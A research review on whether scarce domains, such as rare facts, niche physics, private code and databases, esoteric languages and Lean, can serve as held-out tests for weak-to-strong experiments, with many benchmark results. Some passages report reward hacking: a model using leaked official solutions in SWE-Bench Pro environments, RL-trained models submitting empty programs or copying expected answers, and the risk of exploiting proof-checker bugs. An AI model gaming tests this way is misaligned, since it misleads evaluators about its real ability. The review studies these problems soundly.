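Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in pretraining data. They searched pretraining corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly with around 10 such documents,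 and more than 55% with around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

Two checks suggest that models do badly on questions about rare facts because the training data contains little about them, not because the questions are harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had done badly on them too. For the rarest facts, scarcity had almost the same effect as deletion, so experimenters could use these facts as a holdout without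 retraining a model.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) found the same pattern in *NanoKnow*, a study of nanochat, a family of small models trained on a fully public corpus of 97 million educational web pages. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1–5. When a search of the corpus found no document with the answer, a 1.9-billion-parameter model got only about 1% right. Frequency had no effect on the smallest models, with 561 million parameters, because they could recall almost nothing. This fits the earlier experiments with invented biographies, in which models below a critical size learned almost none of the facts.

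Much larger models can recall far more. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives 10^15 for a similar goal. This extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 models on facts that web pages disagree about, using pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Kimi K3, with more than 10^12 parameters, gave at least one of the documented answers on nearly 98% of questions, but both on only 52%. Some of these facts weren't very rare, however. Each answer also had to appear in an independent, authoritative source such as Wikipedia, and one question was about Mother Teresa's date of birth.

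#### Broad and narrow topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested scholarly knowledge more directly by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. They scored the references from 0 to 1 on whether they were real, accurate and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

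For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\,(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula gives the following scores for two model sizes.

| Topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Difference |
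|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million works | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 32 works | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The larger model's lead is only about a third as big on the narrow topic. This suggests that moving to a niche subfield could shrink the strong student's latent advantage, at least on recall. The comparison is a rough guide, because nobody fine-tuned these models on correct labels and the formula accounts for just 60% of the variation. Listing ten good references is also harder when only 32 works exist.

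### Do methods carry over?

The assumption that methods transfer was badly wrong for some early models. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and compared its accuracy with how often each first number appeared in the pretraining corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. The gap was 17 points on addition, which the model did much better overall.

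Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so they weren't truly scarce. Common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easy to multiply by, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a model applies a half-learned method best to familiar material. In a niche subfield, a weak supervisor might therefore fail to apply a common method that the strong student applies easily.

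Strong models now apply known methods to new problems very well. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* found that the models it tested could not solve most of its research-level problems. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 unpublished research problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

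The researchers used what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, which have new answers but rely on existing techniques. They left out important open problems of the kind that AI has recently solved in mathematics. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers, changing it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

For example, one problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, roughly when information begins to come back out of it. A published paper had solved a similar problem in a five-dimensional spacetime, but the new problem has four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of its authors about a day. Two weaker models found the right formulas but used them without changing the number of dimensions.

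Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access. Many of them depend on specialised formulas that the prompt doesn't provide, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that a few answers leaked. They also ran each test only once. But neither limitation could plausibly explain such a high score across 11 areas of physics.

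### Recall and derivation

Two questions about the same material make the contrast easier to see. Suppose a 1974 paper is the only source that reports how fast heat spreads through a rare mineral. The mineral's thermal diffusivity, *D*, is 0.8 mm² per second.

1. What is the thermal diffusivity of this mineral?
2. This mineral has a thermal diffusivity of 0.8 mm² per second. Roughly how long does heat take to cross a sheet of it 2 mm thick?

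The first question asks for a measured constant. A model that hasn't learned it from the 1974 paper can only guess from similar minerals. The second needs the heat equation, which describes how the temperature *T* at position *x* changes over time *t*:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}$$

For a sheet of thickness *L*, the only combination of *L* and *D* with units of time is $L^2/D$, so the answer is about $2^2/0.8 = 5$ seconds. The exact figure depends on how warm the far side has to get. Many textbooks contain this equation and similar exercises, so deleting the 1974 paper would make no difference to the second question. Only the first question is held out by the scarcity of data. If the second question omitted the value of *D*, a model would need both that value and the method, but only the value would be missing from its pretraining.

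One of Chandra and colleagues' problems has the same form as the second question. The model has to derive the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The prompt gives the properties of the solid, including its refractive index.

Reasoning also helps much less with recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on seven tiers of increasingly obscure facts that nobody can derive, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Letting models reason before answering helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the hardest, where the best models scored only 22–28%. Those scores are low partly because the hardest tier consists of questions that a leading model got wrong. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models were not measurably better at recall after adjusting for size,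 although small models became much better at reasoning over that period.

Neither of the mineral questions would make a good weak-to-strong task. A strong student can't work out the constant, just as it can't work out the meaning of a Kalamang word. Derivations leave much more room for a latent advantage. Without web access, Astra solved 46 of the physics problems and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 25. But pretraining data contains many similar derivations, so a high PGR on these problems could be due to leakage.

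A task in between might work better, such as predicting which of two rare minerals conducts heat faster. The answer depends partly on patterns in the subfield's measurements, which a strong student might recognise even if a weak supervisor missed them. General physics would still help, so this too would be a partial holdout.

### Who checks the answers?

Correct answers can be hard to get in a small subfield. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers check six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the questions or reference answers, 95 were grading mistakes and only 19 were made by the models.

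Those proportions exaggerate the problem, because for four of the benchmarks the experts looked only at questions that a strong model had apparently got wrong on every attempt. But they checked every question in CMT-Benchmark, which specialists in condensed matter theory had written, and they repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped another. They could check only 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in CritPt because too few experts in the right subfields were available.

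Random mistakes in the answer key do less harm to PGR than one might expect. On a yes/no task, if a fraction *e* of the reference answers are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* will appear to score

$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model really score 60%, 70% and 80%. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, they will appear to score 56%, 62% and 68%. PGR is still 0.5, but the gap between supervisor and ceiling has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so the experimenter needs about three times as many test items for the same precision. This calculation ignores any harm from training the ceiling model on flawed answers, which could lower the ceiling and inflate PGR.

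Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the expert who wrote the answer key shares a misconception with the supervisor, the student will lose marks exactly where it has improved on its supervisor. Something similar happened in the physics tests. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

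Problems with numerical answers are easier to grade. Chandra and colleagues asked for a number in nearly every problem, so software could compare most answers with the references. But someone still has to work out each reference answer, and in a field with 40 papers, perhaps only a few people can.

### One review can cover a whole subfield

The number of papers on a subject is also an unreliable measure of what a model's training data contains about it. A single review article can restate most of a subfield's results, explain its methods and point out which claims other researchers doubt.

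A model probably doesn't memorise many facts from seeing a review once. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models gradually forgot newly learned facts unless training repeated them, and varied wording markedly improved recall. However, the same result often appears in a preprint, a journal article, a thesis and a press release before it reaches a review, usually in different words. An experimenter who counts this as one paper could be treating five exposures as one.

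Unpublished results avoid this problem only for a while. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon, but one solution appeared in a paper after testing ended. Training data collected since then may include it.

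## How well does proprietary data serve?

Proprietary data is scarce only for outsiders. A software company may have millions of lines of code that no web crawler has reached, and a hospital may have decades of unpublished records. Little of this is in pretraining data, but the owner may have enough for any experiment.

Correct labels are often plentiful too, because ordinary work produces them. A bug fix usually comes with tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and a database log records the query that an analyst ran. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) drew 800 code review tasks from just two private repositories. The earlier example with a 4-point gap between supervisor and ceiling required about 30,000 test items. A large company could take that many from its own records, but nobody could find that many in Kalamang.

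Outsiders get much less proprietary data. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from the databases of three organisations. Security rules limited the researchers to one month of logs, which yielded 254 usable queries.

### Private libraries

A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. Many companies have internal libraries, and a model that has never been exposed to a library has no information about its function names. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) defines a private library as one that was absent from the model's pretraining data, regardless of who owns it.

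Zan, Chen and colleagues created three tests of this kind in *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022). Two of them, MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval, use copies of the public libraries pandas and NumPy with the names changed, so the problems stay the same and only the names are new. *ToolCoder* (2023) reported that general code models did badly on both and that a tool for searching the documentation helped. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the result shows that unfamiliar names can lower a score even when the problems are no harder.

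*Learning from Execution* (2026) reports that even with documentation in their prompt, models still misuse real functions and invent others. This may be partly because documentation supplies facts and rules but few examples. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) notes that public code rarely shows how to use a private library. *Learning from Execution* addresses the problem by running the model's code and saving what worked and what failed, so that the model builds up its own examples.

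### How far do scores fall on private code?

SWE-Bench Pro, by Deng and colleagues, provides the best public-to-private comparison. It has 731 public problems from 11 open-source codebases and the 276 private ones from 18 startups. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Public | Private | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
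| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |

The last three rows come from the leaderboards for Deng and colleagues' benchmark as of September 2026. The first four are from 2025, when the models had at most 50 steps per problem. Comparing runs with different step limits exaggerates the drop from public to private scores. For example, Sonnet 4 scored 9.1% on the private problems, but its 42.7% on the public problems came from a run with a much higher step limit.

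Every model did worse on private code than on public code, but the stronger models still did better than the weaker ones. GPT-5 was 21 points ahead of GPT-4o on the public problems and 12 points ahead on the private ones. Because these models were not fine-tuned on the task, the lead is only a rough guide to latent advantage.

The newest models have no scores on the private problems. Scale Labs, the research arm of the company behind the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the problems in a revised public set released in September 2026. Current models would probably score far above 51.5% on the private problems too.

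The fall is also less certain than the number of problems suggests. Deng and colleagues found that some public codebases defeated every model more than 90% of the time, while some models solved over half the problems in others. If success rates vary between codebases with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, then the choice of codebases alone gives the public-private difference a standard error of about

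$$15\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{18}} \approx 5.7 \text{ points.}$$

A 10-point fall is then less than two standard errors. All seven models' scores fell, but this adds little evidence because they were scored on the same tests.

If the fall is real, one possible cause is that public scores are too high. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, about an older public test, reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing public code under licences such as the GPL, which they expected developers of closed models to avoid for legal reasons. If that worked, neither set was in the training data and exposure can't explain the fall.

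Missing names are another possible cause. A correct solution fails if its function names differ from those the tests expect, so people added the required names and behaviour to each problem description. Without these additions, GPT-5's score on the public problems fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The private problems also came with extra information, so missing names probably explain little of the remaining fall on those problems, though a model would still lack the startup's unwritten conventions.

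The third possibility is that private code is harder to work with. The two private repositories in the code review study averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source ones. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) tested models on 43 tasks from mature company codebases. The best model fully completed only 14.0% of them, although most partial-credit scores were between 52 and 78 out of 100. The 14.0% reflects a strict standard and demanding tasks, and without a public version for comparison, it doesn't measure the effect of privacy.

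*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends pairing each public task with an unreleased one of similar difficulty, then calculating

$$\text{inflation gap} = \text{score on public tasks} - \text{score on matched private tasks}.$$

In one comparison of 20 models, some scored up to 16 points higher on public tasks than on matched private ones. But even careful matching can miss a difference in difficulty, and it is expensive.

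### Company databases: missing names or harder questions?

BEAVER comes closer to separating the two causes. Its task is to turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One question is about rooms in the "Stata building". To answer it, a model has to find out that the database stores this building as number 32, and that a column called MEET_PLACE in one table matches FCLT_ROOM_KEY in another. Nobody could guess these facts from general knowledge, but a model can find some of them by exploring the database.

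The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a method called ReFoRCE, answered 11.4% of the questions correctly. ReFoRCE had scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0, a demanding test built on public databases. The private databases were also larger, averaging about 102 tables compared with 53 for Spider 2.0, and the correct queries were more than twice as long.

To find out what made the questions hard, Chen and colleagues generated 8,874 more from patterns in the real queries, and experts checked them. Some needed company-specific facts (such as the building number), some needed complex SQL, and some needed both. The table shows ReFoRCE's average accuracy across seven models.

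| | No company-specific facts needed | Company-specific facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple query | Not included | 32.0% |
| Complex query | 7.2% | 5.4% |

Accuracy fell mainly because of query complexity. Among questions that needed company facts, accuracy was 32.0% on simple queries and 5.4% on complex ones. Needing those facts lowered accuracy on complex queries by only 1.8 points, but it was already just 7.2% without that need and had little room to fall. The table has no score for simple queries that don't need company facts, so it doesn't show how much those facts matter when the SQL is easy. It also understates the effect of unfamiliar names, because the questions in the left column also use the private databases' cryptic table and column names.

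Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy recovers when the prompt supplies the missing information. ReFoRCE averaged 9.5% without hints. Telling the models which tables and columns to use, and how to link them, raised this to 18.9%. Adding the company facts and a breakdown of each question into smaller ones raised it to 25.9%. With GPT-5.2, all the hints together raised accuracy from 10.8% to 30.1%.

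That gain of 19.3 points closes a little over a third of the gap to the 62.9% on Spider 2.0. This comparison is rough because the two tests differ and the public score may come from another model. Ordinary documentation would probably help less, because it would describe every table, whereas the hints listed only the tables in the correct answer and included SQL for parts of the question.

Chen and colleagues examined 275 answers that were wrong despite the hints and found that 46.8% of the errors were in the structure or calculations of the query, such as adding up totals at the wrong level. Models can make these mistakes in any database. Most of the drop in performance on BEAVER therefore seems to come from harder questions, and a smaller part from private names and facts.

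For a weak-to-strong experiment, proprietary data divides the same way as the niche sciences. A strong student can't work out a private building number by reasoning, just as it can't work out a measured constant. With complex SQL, as with a physics derivation, the student could have a latent advantage, but there could also be leakage.

### Was the reward modelling PGR low because the data was private?

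Burns and colleagues recovered the least of the performance gap, usually about 10%, on the one task that used proprietary data, OpenAI's own comparisons of ChatGPT answers. This may suggest that the share of the gap recovered (PGR) collapses without leakage, but it does not establish that.

But keeping the comparisons private withheld very little, because pretraining data includes many similar public judgements. OpenAI also owned both the comparisons and the models, so the models may have been trained on the comparisons even though outsiders couldn't see them. PGR was low for some pairs of models on chess despite heavy exposure, so a low PGR can have causes other than a lack of exposure.

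Reward modelling differs from the language tasks in other ways too. People often disagree about which answer is better, and their choices may depend on instructions from the company. Student size also affects PGR, and in the headline comparison the student was a model at the level of GPT-3.5 for reward modelling but GPT-4 for the language tasks and chess.

Copying the supervisor's mistakes explains little of the difference. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of stopping training at the best possible moment, before the student had copied too many errors. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, so it would have widened the difference between them.

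The best evidence that privacy played some part is that PGR rose when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, which gave it some of the private material it might have lacked. But the same training might help just as much with public conversations. A fair test would repeat the experiment with the same models on public preference data. The human researchers in Wen and colleagues' study also recovered little on a different set of chat preferences, so low recovery isn't unique to OpenAI's data.

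### How private data leaks

Private data can reach a training corpus without its owner noticing. An employee may copy internal code to a public account, where anyone can copy (fork) it, and the fork stays online after the original is removed. Programmers also paste code into chatbots, and some providers train on conversations unless users opt out.

Owners who sell data to researchers, as the startups sold their code to Deng and colleagues, may also sell it to AI developers for training. An experimenter would have to ask the owner who else has a licence, and a startup that later closes or changes hands may not be able to answer.

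Testing a closed model can expose the data, because the questions have to be sent to the developer's servers. For this reason, Scale Labs lists a model only if its developer is seeing the questions for the first time. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to draft new questions about their private databases and then tested the same model on them. The databases were therefore no longer entirely unseen, though this doesn't mean OpenAI trained on the material. An anonymised version of BEAVER is now online, so future models may well train on it.

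Solutions can also leak through the test environment rather than through training. In March 2026, a user of one of the programs that run SWE-Bench Pro reported that its test environments contained each project's full history, including the official solution. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 trial tasks. The program's maintainers fixed the problem within a week, but the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards don't show which scores came from the fixed version.

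### Tests that outsiders can't check

Keeping a test secret protects it from leaking but also hides its mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit, estimated that about 30% of the 731 problems in the public half of this comparison were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only months earlier.

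Outsiders can't audit the 276 private problems in the same way, so scores may also have fallen because a larger share of those problems is broken. Suppose a model solves 80% of the sound problems and none of the broken ones. It will score 56% if 30% of the problems are broken, but 48% if 40% are. Its score would drop by those 8 points even if the sound problems were no harder.

Company data has the same drawback. *BenchPress* (2025) points out that privacy rules force each organisation to test models in-house on its own data. A company could run a weak-to-strong experiment that way, using open models on its own computers so that the data doesn't leak. Other researchers would then have to trust that its answer key was correct and that the data had never left the company.

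## How well do rare formal systems serve?

A formal system has exact rules for what counts as valid and what follows from it. Brainfuck is one example. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, counted 2,275 public GitHub repositories for another, the programming language Idris, and 3,049 for Agda, a minor proof assistant. (A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own language.)

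These systems are attractive as holdouts because software can supply correct answers even where there is little text. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, tests show whether the code does its job, and a proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows. An experimenter could create a yes/no task by having a model write thousands of candidate programs and using the tests to label each one right or wrong. Getting 30,000 test items this way would take little more than computer time. However, the labels are only as accurate as the tests, and the student mustn't have access to the checker, or it wouldn't need the weak labels.

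### One task in two languages

Suppose the task is to read two digits and print their sum. In Python, this takes two lines:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck, it takes one:

```
,>,<[->+<]++++++++[->------<]>.
```

Given 34, both programs print 7. The table shows what a model that knows Python would still have to learn.

| Step | Python | Brainfuck | What is new |
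|---|---|---|---|
| Read the digits | `a, b = input()` | `,>,` | Values go into unnamed cells on a tape |
| Add them | `+` | `<[->+<]` | A loop empties one cell into the other, one unit at a time |
| Correct for character codes | `int()` | `++++++++[->------<]` | The program subtracts 48 by taking away 6 eight times |
| Print the result | `print()` | `>.` | The pointer has to be on the right cell |

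The plan of reading, adding and printing transfers from Python, as does the knowledge that computers store the character "0" as the number 48. Keeping track of the pointer and the contents of every cell takes practice, because Python does this automatically. The Brainfuck program fails on sums above 9. Given 39, Python prints 12, but Brainfuck prints "<", the character with code 60. Fixing this would require more loops to split the sum into two digits.

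An ordinary new language requires much less relearning. In MoonBit, a general-purpose language released in 2024, the code to compute the volume of a cube is `return l * l * l;`, the same as in Java.

### How far do scores fall?

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same 227 hard problems in nine languages. Two of the languages, MoonBit and Gleam, were so new that the models had probably seen very little of them. The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the models each solved on the first attempt, without help.

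| Language | GitHub repositories | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | o3-mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70.6 | 88.9 | 18 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 72.6 | 86.4 | 14 |
| R | 981,000 | 47.9 | 80.1 | 32 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 7 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 31.6 | 84.0 | 52 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 48.4 | 73.2 | 25 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 33.0 | 52.1 | 19 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
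| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |

On average, o3-mini leads Qwen 2.5 Coder by 16 points in Python and Java and by 27 in the five languages from R to Racket, but has no lead in Gleam and MoonBit. This roughly matches the earlier argument that the strong model's advantage can widen as a domain gets scarcer, then disappear. The match is only rough because the lead varies a lot between languages, and because o3-mini is a reasoning model while Qwen 2.5 Coder is not.

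The label "low-resource" is used loosely for programming languages, as it is for human ones. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (2024) applies it to R, which has nearly a million repositories. A language's popularity also doesn't reliably predict how well models score in it. Of the four models, all but o3-mini did better in Lua than in R on the hard problems, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. But similarity doesn't explain every result. In *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023), the best language to train on for spotting duplicated TypeScript code was JavaScript, as one would expect, but for COBOL it was Haskell.

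Sharma and Chopra found a similar collapse in five esoteric programming languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model scored above 11.2% in the esoteric languages. Nearly every problem solved in those languages came from the easiest quarter of the set.

GPT-5.4's errors suggest two obstacles. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs were not valid code. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which have somewhat more public code than most of the others, only 15–20% were invalid. More often, its programs in these two languages ran but gave the wrong output, because it had mistranslated the algorithm into the language's few commands.

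Scarcity can't fully explain these scores, because esoteric languages are awkward by design. The drop in scores for Gleam and MoonBit is better evidence about the effect of scarcity, since both are practical languages. Most failures in these two languages were syntax errors, which the same models rarely made in most of the better-known languages.

### What do manuals, examples and error messages add?

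Most of these models improved when the prompt supplied some of the information missing from their pretraining. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Sharma and Chopra put the manual in every prompt, so their other two columns show the effect of adding examples or error messages to that prompt.

| Model and language | No help | Manual | Examples | Error messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
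| GPT-5, Idris | 39 | 61 | Not tested | 96 |
| GPT-4o, MoonBit (hard problems) | 0.9 | 6.1 | 8.1 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4, Befunge-98 | Not tested | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Brainfuck | Not tested | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

The Idris result comes from Li and Krishnamachari, who used 56 practice exercises. GPT-5 revised each failed program up to 20 times, using compiler errors and then any failed tests. It solved 90% of the matching exercises in Python and 74% in Erlang, but with only one attempt at each. So the 96% in Idris doesn't mean that GPT-5 was better at Idris than at Python.

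On the difficult exercises, most revisions fixed compiler errors, and few more were needed once the program compiled. This fits the idea that GPT-5 already knew the algorithms and mainly lacked the notation. Test failures reported by the exercise website helped much less, raising the score to only 48%.

Feedback doesn't always help this much. *PROBE* (2026) reports that compiler messages raised scores by an average of about 5 percentage points across the languages and models tested, which was still more than the gain from including an example in the prompt. Examples seem to work best when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra saw an average gain of just 0.8 points from three examples. They contrast this with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

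### Agents that write Python instead

The low scores on esoteric languages didn't last. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, retested four of the languages a few months later. This time the models worked as agents that could save files, run code without limit and make three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 6.2% in the earlier study.

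| Agent | LiveCodeBench (common languages) | Average of four esoteric languages | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 24.7 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.9 | 11.3 | 5.0 |

Five of the six agents score within about 3 points of each other on LiveCodeBench, a mainstream programming test, but they range from 11.3% to 99.7% on the esoteric languages. A gap that large would be very useful in a weak-to-strong experiment, but on Brainfuck most of it came from skill in a common programming language.

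The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 24,500 bytes long and passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse code for common operations such as printing a number.

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64. For GPT-5.4, generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those written in Python. For Opus, Rust generators worked somewhat less well.

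Telling weaker agents about the strategy barely helped. Giving them working Python helper code, without solutions, raised the number of problems Sonnet solved from 12 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7. The middling agents mostly lacked the ability to build the tools, and more text about Brainfuck might not have changed that.

To keep Brainfuck scarce, an experimenter would therefore have to stop the student from turning it into a Python task. Even then, the student might have had earlier practice, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule out.

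### Training against a checker

Training data for a formal system can also stop being scarce when developers use the system's checker to create more. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) describes an early method called MultiPL-T. A model translates Python functions into a rarer language, such as OCaml or Racket, and software discards every translation that fails its tests. The method produced tens of thousands of examples for five languages, and models fine-tuned on them improved.

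Reinforcement learning can dispense with example solutions altogether. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Julia and Fortran each account for about 0.1% or less of the largest public collection of code. The method has four steps:

1. Restate each problem so that a solution reads some input and prints an answer. The same tests then work in any language.
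2. Have the model write 32 programs for the problem.
3. Run each program. Its reward is 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model to make the successful programs more likely and the failures less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how a program's reward $R_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one program out of 32 succeeds, its value is about 5.6 and each failure's is about −0.18, so a rare success has a large influence. If all 32 fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so it needs some initial ability.

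It needs remarkably little. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that training could start from an accuracy of 0.09%. If every problem were equally hard, a group of 32 programs would contain at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-0.0009)^{32} \approx 2.8\%.$$

The main training set has 5,369 problems, of which about 150 would provide a useful signal in the first pass, before the model improved. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model rivalled open models with 16 to 70 billion parameters.

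The reward has to be strict. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave partial credit for code that ran without errors, or that passed only the public tests, models learned to submit empty programs or to copy the expected answers into their code.

This kind of training gives a model demonstrations (its own successful programs) and judgements (the test results) that were never on the web, so searching the pretraining data would not reveal them. Sharma and Chopra argue, plausibly, that developers have no commercial reason to train models on esoteric languages. But setup takes little time, since Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues needed only about an hour each for OCaml and Fortran. A well-known benchmark could also give developers a reason to try.

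A small amount of ordinary text can also end the scarcity. Giagnorio and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 Coder's base model on 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit code and documentation, after removing anything that matched the test problems. The model then solved 25.9% of the hard problems. They restored its ability to follow instructions by adding the difference between the weights of the original chat and base versions, which raised the score to 32.6%. For Gleam, the same procedure used 28.3 million tokens and raised the score from 0% to 26.1%.

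### How Lean stopped being scarce

Lean, a proof assistant, shows how completely a domain can stop serving as a holdout. Its main public library, Mathlib, is small compared with the public code in common programming languages. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert was surprised that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps in proof assistants, but the expert still had to guide it through each project.

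By autumn 2026, AI agents were formalizing some of the hardest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. People occasionally set priorities, but according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians directed Axiom's agents, which took 24 days.

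Neither company's announcement explains how its models learned Lean, but reinforcement learning using feedback from Lean's proof checker is an established method. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned this way.

The agents have also made Lean text plentiful. The Fermat proof runs to 13 million lines and the classification to 43.1 million, which together is more than 20 times the length of Mathlib. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million separate declarations in the classification alone. Both proofs are on GitHub, where developers can collect them for pretraining.

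These projects also show how good a checker's answers can be. Formalizing the classification in Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that experts had missed. But checkers are software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. A less popular proof assistant has fewer people looking for such bugs, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit one.

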